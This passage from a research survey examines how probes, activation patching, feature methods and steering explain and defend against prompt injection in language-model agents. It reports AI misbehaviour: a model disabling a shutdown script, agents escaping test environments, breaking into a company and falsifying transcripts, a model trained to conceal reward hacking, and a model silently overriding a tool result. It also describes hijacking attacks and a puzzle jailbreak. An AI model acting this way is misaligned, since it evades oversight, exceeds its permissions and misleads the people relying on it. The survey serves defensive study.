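The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along d, and I − P keeps the remainder. The first patch therefore copies only the donor's position along the role direction, and the second copies everything else. Suppose activations have two entries, with d = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 0) and h_D = (2, 2). The donor differs from the recipient by (1, 2). The part of this difference along d has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so it is 2.2d = (1.32, 1.76), and the remainder is (−0.32, 0.24). Adding these parts to h gives (2.32, 1.76) for the first patch and (0.68, 0.24) for the second.

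| Layer of Qwen-2.5-7B | Whole activation: flips | Along the role direction: flips | Remainder: flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

From layer 18 on, a change along one direction, d, redirected the choice of tool far more often than a change along all other directions combined. Patching along d shifted the difference between the two tools' raw scores by less than 1 at layer 16 but by 28.5 at layer 18.

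The result is odd, though, because both requests are genuine instructions from the user, so they have the same role and differ only in the tool they need. If d measured only role, donor and recipient would have about the same position along it, and copying that position would change very little. The direction must therefore also carry information about the coming action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to an edit along d and does not establish how an unmodified model uses that direction. *Who is In Charge?* describes a similar mismatch between a direction's label and its effect. Steering meant to favour the system message made the model follow instructions more strongly whichever role had given them.

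### Swapping hijacked and resisted states

Yu and colleagues studied a more realistic attack, using runs from AgentDojo's Slack environment. They paired runs that had the same user task and the same surrounding tool output. In one run of each pair, the agent carried out the attacker's command, and in the other it ignored the command and finished the user's task. They then swapped activations between the two runs at the last token before the agent's next action.

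At layer 20, where the swap worked best, the researchers raised attack success to 65.4% by inserting a state from a hijacked run into runs where the attack had failed. The opposite swap lowered attack success in hijacked runs to 15.2%. When they instead used a random direction, a random activation from the same layer or a different token, the attack succeeded in only 5.6% to 7.5% of the runs where it had previously failed.

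The rise to 65.4% is the more informative result, because random changes can stop an attack, as Mogford's experiments showed, but are unlikely to make an agent carry out an attacker's specific goal. The state at the last token before the action can therefore cause compliance in a realistic task. The swap does not show why the agent complies, because it transfers every difference between the two runs. The hijacked activation might represent the attacker's command as authorised, or it might contain a nearly finished plan to call a particular tool. Yu and colleagues also reduced attack success with edits that need no donor run, but these worked only at suitable positions and transferred poorly between sources of text.

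### Why a readable signal may have no effect

At layer 8 of Qwen3-4B, a probe can detect an attack but a patch rarely changes the outcome. One reason is that attention can restore the overwritten information from other tokens. Another, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest.

Wen and colleagues' data suggest that the early signal partly reflects vocabulary. When their harmless queries used words typical of attacks, a detector at layer 1 had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.993 at layer 24. The signal also exists before a model has learned to follow or refuse instructions. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has only been pretrained, a probe at layer 1 separated injections from ordinary queries perfectly, yet the model complied 65% of the time. Instruction training cut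 compliance to 28% without changing the probe's accuracy, so the improvement must have come from how the model uses the information.

Even when a model does use a property, the best direction for detecting it is usually not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a mathematical reason. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without some concept, and let Σ describe how activations vary within each group. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe is

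w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

whereas the usual direction for steering is Δμ itself. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is higher by 1 on average when the concept is present, and the second is the same either way. Both have random variation with variance 1, and most of that variation is shared, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference in averages is then (1, 0), but the best probe is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second entry cancels the shared noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. Pushing the model along (1, −0.9), however, also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

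Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes, scaling each to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best direction for steering.

The same split appears when system and user instructions conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conflicts such as whether to answer in JSON, a structured data format, or plain prose. The model followed the system message in only 10% of them. A probe predicted with 97% accuracy which side would win, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only which instructions and prompt styles were involved. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system message 13.2% of the time without intervention.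 Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Each of those probes worked poorly alone, which suggests that averaging removed details specific to individual conflicts.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which features of a single probe affect a model's answers. The probe detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They decomposed its direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and then deleted features while the model labelled statements true or false. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Deleting features on which only the probe relied heavily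 flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. A probe can thus contain some causally important features along with many that hardly matter, and researchers cannot tell which are which from its weights alone.

A better probe does not guarantee a better repair either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a probe that separated hazardous from harmless cases in a safety-critical task with an AUROC of 0.982, yet the model missed 79 hazards. One steering method corrected 19 of them but spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. Another, based on 3,695 features associated with hazards, corrected none. Prompt injection shows a similar gap between detection and behaviour. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues detected exposure in the hidden states of all eight models they tested, but Qwen3-8B and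 gpt-oss-20b complied with more than 40% of attacks in difficult AgentDojo settings. The two largest models rarely complied.

### Natural attacks, agents and reasoning models

The flip rates of 77% to 92% come from synthetic attacks on one kind of assistant. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment in other settings, usually with a control in which they made a random change of the same size.

| Setting | Model | Resistant average: flips | Random change: flips |
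|---|---|---|---|
| Varied attacks from two public collections | Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Attacks from the BIPIA collection, moved into the user's message | Qwen3-4B | 69.6% | 13.0% |
| Attacks written by players of the Gandalf game | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Indirect injections on 300 topics | Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Poisoned tool outputs from the InjecAgent test | Mistral-7B | 28% | 31% |
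| Synthetic attacks, with written reasoning switched on | Qwen3-4B | 21% | not reported |
| Synthetic attacks, mixture-of-experts model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 4% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the location of the effect is more stable than its size. For the varied natural attacks, the flip rate peaked at layer 24, where 11 of 90 runs flipped, compared with 9 of 90 at the last layer. These results are weak evidence for layer 24 in particular but better evidence for a late effect, since almost nothing flipped in the first half of the network. Using averages computed from the same collections did not raise the flip rate. The average from the customer-service experiment flipped 18.9% of runs, compared with 12.2% for the average from matched attacks.

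Patching probably fails on indirect injections because of the average it uses. The researchers hid commands in simulated search results on 300 topics, and Qwen3-4B obeyed a quarter of them. Averaging the resistant runs over so many topics produces a vector near the middle of the whole dataset. That vector differs from any one compliant run mostly in topic, so patching it in works no better than noise. The choice of average made a large difference in a separate pilot with 60 prompts. At layer 24, the average from direct attacks flipped 95.5% of the 44 compliant runs, while the pilot's own resistant average flipped 15.9%. The two experiments used different prompts, so 95.5% and 43.3% are not directly comparable.

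The failure in agents is harder to interpret. Probes perfectly separated poisoned tool outputs from clean ones from the first layer on, but were much worse at predicting whether the agent would comply, with an AUROC of 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. No patch at a single token beat the random control. Wen and colleagues think that an agent's decision takes shape over several generated steps, so no one token controls it. Yet Yu and colleagues substantially changed attack success on AgentDojo by swapping one token's activation. They used a different model and paired each run with another on the same task, which avoids the dilution that weakened the average for indirect injections. Wen and colleagues also had few compliant runs, 36 on InjecAgent and 10 on AgentDojo. Their negative result may therefore reflect a poor donor, and is not strong evidence that an agent's compliance has no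 concentrated state.

In reasoning models, the decision can also form in the text that the model writes before its answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in one such model depends jointly on its activations and its written reasoning, which fits the weaker effect of a single patch in reasoning models. Wen and colleagues found almost no effect in the one mixture-of-experts model they tested, and they leave the reason open. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Both designs are common among current models, so the clearest results come from a type of model that is becoming less representative.

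### Does the patch only insert a refusal?

In the customer-service experiment, resisting an attack meant declining the request, so the resistant average is also the average state of a model about to refuse. Patching it in might simply make the model decline whatever the user asked, without involving any recognition of an attack or upholding of the system message.

For the disguised attacks, the resistant average from direct attacks flipped 96.5% of cases at layer 30. A random change of the same size flipped none, so damage alone does not stop compliance. The average state from harmless queries flipped 42.1%, so erasing the traces of the attack may explain part of the effect but not all of it.

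Wen and colleagues also checked whether the patch might carry over differences between the prompts. They chose prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted in repeated runs, then patched layer 24. Without a patch, the model resisted 57% of the time.

| Activation patched in | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of resistant runs | 0.93 |
| Resistant run with matching content | 0.87 |
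| Average of compliant runs | 0.54 |
| Random change of the same size | 0.15 |

The matched donor's high score makes it unlikely that the topic or wording of the prompt explains the effect. The random change made resistance much rarer, so disturbance alone does not make this model more likely to refuse. But the patch may transfer only a general tendency to refuse, because a resistant run differs from a compliant one in being about to refuse, even when the content is the same.

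Other research makes this explanation plausible. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, which models decline for reasons ranging from harmful content to missing information. The directions were clearly different, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The results on indirect injections also fit this explanation. When the average from direct attacks flipped 95.5% of the pilot runs, the model produced coherent refusals. An assistant that reads a document with a planted command should normally ignore the command and answer the user's question, so a refusal blocks the attack but leaves the question unanswered.

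Researchers could separate the two explanations by patching the resistant average into runs where a customer asks an ordinary question about the company's products. The model would refuse if the patch carries a general refusal, and answer normally if the patch is specific to attacks. Wen and colleagues varied what they patched in, but they only patched runs that contained an attack.

The AgentDojo swaps are some evidence that refusal is not the full explanation. Yu and colleagues took the donor activations from runs in which the model ignored the attacker and completed the user's task, so the activations did not come from a model about to refuse everything. But for these swaps they report only how often the attack succeeded, so an agent that dropped both the user's task and the attacker's would count as having resisted the attack.

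## Explaining a single failure with circuits, features and translated activations

Yu and colleagues often made an agent carry out an attacker's goal by copying in one activation from a hijacked run, but the swap did not show what that activation represented. A probe cannot fully show this either, because it detects only what its trainer chose in advance. Researchers have built other tools to try to explain more, by breaking an activation into parts they can name, tracing how those parts produce one answer, or translating the activation into prose.

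### Splitting an activation into features

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to take a probe apart. Its input is an activation h, and its output is a list of feature strengths f, from which it then rebuilds the activation:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises active features. The features far outnumber the entries in the activation, but only a few are active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

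In the toy model from the first section, the planted command produced the activation (1.5, −0.5, 1.0). Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0, 1) and responds to requests to forward mail, and another has the direction (1, −1, 0) and responds to talk of meetings. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, the two features add up to (1.4, −0.5, 0.9), which reconstructs the activation with a squared error of 0.02.

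Researchers can check faithfulness by putting the rebuilt activation into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old, but *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on these methods, explains that some loss is unavoidable because the pressure to use few features always reduces accuracy. The same text points out that the features would not be unique even if the error were zero. For example, the toy activation also equals 0.5 × (3, −1, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1), and those two directions might suggest quite different names. Even a convincing label is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers still have to test by changing the feature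 and watching the output.

### Tracing one answer through the network

An attribution graph starts from a prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and its links estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. In the version that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers replace the model's feed-forward parts with a network of nameable features, hold the attention patterns fixed as they were in the real run, and add error terms for whatever the features miss. The contribution of feature s to feature t is then

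A(s→t) = strength of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for the planted command has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 towards a forwarding call, it contributes 1.2. A feature for the user's request with a strength of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.6. To check a graph, researchers suppress a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as predicted.

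Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar failure in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The case is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the harmful request comes from the user and not from an outside document. The user sets a word puzzle whose solution is the name of a weapon and asks how to make one. The model refuses the same request when it is put plainly, but when given the puzzle, it writes out the word and starts a sentence of instructions before refusing.

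The graph shows two causes of the delay. First, separate groups of features each supply a piece of the word, and the model combines the pieces only in its output, so until it has written the word it has no internal representation of the weapon that could trigger a refusal. Second, after it has written the word, features that favour grammatical and consistent continuations keep the sentence going, and the model refuses when it can begin a new one.

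This is a more specific explanation than a probe or a patch could give, but it does not carry over to planted commands. Wen and colleagues' probes detected attacks from the first layer on in models that still complied, so late recognition is unlikely to explain why those models obeyed. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that information from an email reached the last token but not why the model attended to it, which is much of what an engineer studying prompt injection would want to know.

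The researchers found their graphs satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a fraction of the computation, and the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work to interpret. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are weak evidence of how well a typical failure can be explained.

### Translating an activation into words

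Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of a newer method, gives the motive for it: the earlier tools "don't speak for themselves" and produce complex outputs that someone must interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One language model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

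FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. The score is 0 for always guessing h̄ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

That score does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They admit that this introduces unknown biases, and a verbaliser trained on imagined thoughts could plausibly keep producing them.

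They checked for several kinds of unfaithfulness. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not contain a hidden code shared by the two models. But the descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over neighbouring tokens. These accuracy checks work only for claims that can be compared with the input, which excludes claims about what the model intends.

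Editing a description gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system message contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one token in the system message, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and changing the activation in a random direction had less effect. The edit did not specify an answer, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward, not just which words it favoured.

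This is the closest of their experiments to a conflict between instructions. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service.

### A tool result that the model ignored

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers found a failure involving tool output. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system message told the model to report results accurately, yet the model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

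The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later drew on that result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead. An attribution graph supported the view that the model had used its own result. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

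A prompt injection is roughly the reverse, because the tool output prevails when it should not. The same comparison could show how much the user's request and the planted command each contribute to a forwarding call. But arithmetic is an easy case because the two candidate answers differ in a single digit. An agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it calls a tool, and each token of that reasoning would need its own graph.

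Length is also a problem for natural language autoencoders. Describing every token of a 200-token email would take about 100,000 tokens of output, and the researchers consider the method impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens. Sampling a few tokens saves money but can miss the important ones. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated, descriptions of 50 random tokens per reply revealed the suspicion less often than the model stated it outright. A decision to obey an email might also appear at only a few tokens, which sampling could miss. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs less computation, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to list the concepts a model represents there. It could cover far more tokens, but it produces lists of words rather than the prose descriptions an autoencoder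 gives.

### Injected instructions and real incidents

Few published studies apply any of these tools to prompt injection. Researchers have used them to study poems, arithmetic, jailbreaks and hidden goals, while studies of planted instructions rely mostly on probes and patching.

The hidden-goal experiments at least show how the tools can help an investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and to conceal this. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered, because a natural language autoencoder trained two-thirds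 of the way through the network missed the connecting idea. Investigators of a real hijacking would not know the right layer in advance.

Real incidents have so far produced little public evidence of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The main model was not available for the investigators to question. The agents were not obeying planted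 text, but investigators of a prompt injection would face the same difficulty if they had only the agent's own account of why it acted.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has invested heavily in investigating recent incidents, including one that arose during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They concern a model's own misconduct, so they are evidence of demand for interpretability tools more than of the tools' ability to explain an injection.

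### Two teams change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would no longer have the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on concrete test tasks. It was disappointed by the results of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. It also found that most techniques struggle with large models, agents and long written reasoning, all of which are involved when an email assistant reads a planted command.

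Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, largely by measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, and later concluded that this measure had revealed little about their usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that detectors built from nameable features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, contrary to the team's prediction. In a partial exception, another group found that sparse autoencoders had an advantage in detecting personal information, though not on English text alone. The team's result removes one reason to hope that a more interpretable prompt injection detector would also handle new attacks better.

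The team still rates sparse autoencoders highly for finding things nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for the purpose and trying simple methods first. One of its examples is a conflict between instructions. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it could not reconcile finishing the task with being shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Stating the priority is less promising against an attacker, who can write new text that makes it unclear again.

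A year later, according to Lindsey, Anthropic's team shifted its priorities from fully explaining neural networks to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers already need interpretability to understand misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down how. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning is less useful to an overseer, and monitors that read activations directly are needed more urgently.

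### How complete could an explanation be?

These decisions reflect what two teams found productive, and DeepMind's team writes in its post that more ambitious work might still succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. DeepMind's team thinks a network has some legible structure behind its main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules that also affect its performance. Attackers can search that tail for whatever works, so explaining the main behaviour does not guarantee security.

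Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues for deeper understanding because developers who cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict its harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, so a demand for early results may exclude them. The DeepMind team partly accepts this and wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, is harsher about the results of the new approach. It objects that no one can trace which part of an activation led to a natural language autoencoder's description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

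The most optimistic recent argument is that researchers overestimated how tangled networks are. Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward part, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes much of that impression to poor tools and to design flaws in early image models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these responses have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

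If these figures hold up, researchers could study a network's own parts without first training a second network to approximate them. But the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how broadly one defines a single job and how many weak responses one counts. Knowing what each neuron responds to also does not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a tool call. The neurons are all in the feed-forward parts, but attention carries a planted command from the email to the point where the agent acts.

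## Repairing the failure by changing activations or architecture

If researchers have found what makes a model obey a planted command, changing it should stop the obedience without affecting ordinary work. A repaired email assistant would ignore a planted command to forward the inbox but still summarise the message containing it. Preserving ordinary work matters as much as stopping the obedience because many kinds of disturbance can break an attack, as Mogford's experiments showed. A repair also has to work without the donor runs that activation patching copies from, since a deployed assistant has no second run.

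### Subtracting the excess along one direction

Yu and colleagues designed an edit that needs no donor. At one layer and one token, it measures how far the activation h lies along a chosen direction d of length 1. If the result exceeds μ, the average for harmless prompts, the edit subtracts the excess, multiplied by a strength λ:

h ← h − λ · max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) · d

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), μ = 1.8 and h = (2, 2). Then ⟨h, d⟩, the position along d, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, which exceeds μ by 1.0. With λ = 1, the edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.4, 1.2), which lies 1.8 along d. An activation of (1, 0) lies 0.6 along d, below μ, so the edit doesn't change it.

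The main tests used λ = 32. In the example, that would move the activation from 2.8 to −29.2 along d, far past the harmless average. An edit this strong does not restore a normal state, so its success is weaker evidence about the cause than the success of an edit that only returned the activation to the average.

On controlled tasks, d was the role direction from the patching experiments. The edit cut attack success in Qwen-2.5-7B from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on harmless tasks unchanged. Weaker edits did less, and at λ = 16, 36% of attacks still succeeded. In a separate test with six tools, the attacker tried to plant an argument in a tool call, such as a recipient's address. The edit lowered the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless arguments fell from 92.5% to 91.2%. In a smaller Qwen model, however, attack success fell only from 34% to 28%, which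 could be chance.

### Testing the edit on agents

The role direction stopped working when Yu and colleagues moved to AgentDojo. In 240 attacked runs in its Slack environment, attack success was 34.6% without an edit, 33.8% with the role direction and 34.2% with a random direction. A direction computed from outcomes (the average activation in hijacked runs minus the average in resisted ones) lowered attack success to 21.2% in Slack. A direction computed the same way for the Workspace environment lowered it there from 31.2% to 18.8%. Performance on harmless tasks changed by less than two percentage points. When they left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested on it, the edit kept 70–75% of its effect, so it does not depend entirely on familiar attacks.

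The outcome direction is a useful repair but a poorer test of an explanation than the role direction. The role direction had a meaning before anyone tried it, while the outcome direction, like the swapped activations, may capture any difference between hijacked and resisted runs.

Another set of 96 runs per model, in which attacks usually succeeded, shows how much the position of the edit matters.

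| Where the edit applies | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| The injected words | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe detected injections much better from activations at the last token than from those at the injected words (AUROC 0.972 against 0.842). But editing activations at the injected words stopped injections slightly better than editing them at the last token, so the best place to detect an injection is not necessarily the best place to stop it.

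Longer runs were harder to repair. When the researchers edited only the last token, moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised attack success from 22.5% to 25.0% in the shortest runs, but from 38.6% to 84.1% in runs of three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall rate to 32.3%, and editing the last token at both layers 20 and 22 lowered it to 27.1%. As with early patches, attention may restore what the edit removed. Attention to the markers around the tool output did rise between layers 20 and 24, but this increase is not enough to identify which components undo the edit.

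The edits also transferred poorly between channels, the routes by which outside text reaches the agent. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs cut the success rate of similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment or through the agent's stored memory. A direction learned from memory attacks cut their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5%. Even within AgentDojo, a direction learned in Slack lowered attack success in the Workspace environment only from 31.2% to 30.5%.

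If a single internal signal of authority caused compliance everywhere, one direction should work across channels, but the directions transferred poorly. Yu and colleagues found little sign that this was because the directions encoded the channel itself. After they removed the part of the activation that identified the channel, a probe could still read the role, and the edit kept 96.1% of its effect in the matched setting. So the reason remains unknown. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed edit also gave no protection against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without it and 27.4% with it.

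### Steering all tool output, or only after an alarm

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, edits every token of every tool output while the model reads it. The defence needs to know where the tool output begins and ends, but not whether it contains an attack. At a few layers, it replaces each activation with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ is the typical spread of activations along d, and α is a fixed strength. The fraction has length 1, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. Russinovich computes d separately for each model from pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model follows an embedded instruction.

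Across five open models, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. They lost more usefulness when a task required reasoning about the edited text. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on one of the two models that Russinovich tested most deeply, and from 73% to 18.8% on the other.

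Other defences intervene only when a probe flags a possible attack, which leaves most harmless inputs alone but makes protection depend on the probe. Dong and colleagues respond to a flag by adding a reminder to the model's reasoning. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead steer the activations of models that accept images, video and sound. They train probes to distinguish following the user from following the attacker, and find several perpendicular directions that do so accurately. Steering along some of these directions also impairs the model's answers, so they search for a combination that keeps the answer to the user's request likely. After the first output token, they steer only as strongly as needed to move the activation well into the "following the user" side.

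With images, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time without the defence and 0.1% with it. Accuracy on the user's question under attack rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% the model achieved on clean images. The defence added about three milliseconds. Part of the drop in successful attacks comes from a final probe that replaces suspicious answers with a refusal. Without the probe, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The tests used only one user instruction and one injected instruction, which asked the model to print a random string.

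In *ICON*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change attention directly, having observed that successful injections tend to concentrate it on a few tokens. When their probe detects this pattern, the defence weakens the strongest attention links in the affected parts of the network and spreads that attention over the rest of the context. In Qwen3-8B, average attack success fell from 32.7% to 0.4%. The agent completed the user's task in 53.8% of attacked cases, compared with 43.1% without a defence and 43.2% with a separate guard model that stopped nearly all attacks. Without any attack, it completed 69.8%, so the defence recovered less than half of the lost performance. Training took under two minutes on 255 examples. On attacks from other collections, the probe detected 98.0% in AgentDojo but only 80.1% in InjecAgent, and the defence cannot correct attacks the probe misses.

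Steering can also disturb behaviour unrelated to prompt injection. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a common steering method changed the success rate of jailbreaks, with larger effects in larger models, and made models refuse harmless requests more often. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo would not reveal either problem.

### Marking the source of every token

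Developers can also show the model more clearly where each token came from by making the token's starting vector depend on its source. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second, learned vector to each token, chosen according to which of four sources the token came from: system, user, data or the model's own output. The application supplies the labels, and fine-tuning teaches the model to use them. The paper reports average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% on one set of tests and 18.68% on another.

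Zverev and colleagues rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. Their method, ASIDE, divides each vector's entries into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a rotation of 90 degrees. A token that starts as (1.0, 0.2) in an instruction starts as (−0.2, 1.0) in an email. The rotation adds no trainable parameters and keeps distances between data tokens the same, so the model can reuse much of what it has learned. The model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

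The researchers fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks, and compared them with conventional models that had text markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. On two tests of indirect injection in text and code, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. On two others, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. General usefulness was similar in most comparisons. The added vectors of Wu and colleagues gave almost no average improvement under the same training. Results from a probe suggest a reason. With either method, the probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but with added vectors that advantage largely disappeared in later layers.

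Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation mattered. They took 1,000 prompts containing an injected instruction and gave only the injected words the unrotated vectors normally reserved for instructions. With the wording unchanged, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the rotation. It does not show that the lack of such a signal caused every failure in ordinary models, because fine-tuning had taught this model to use a signal that ordinary models never receive. The tests also covered only single exchanges, not agents that call tools over many steps.

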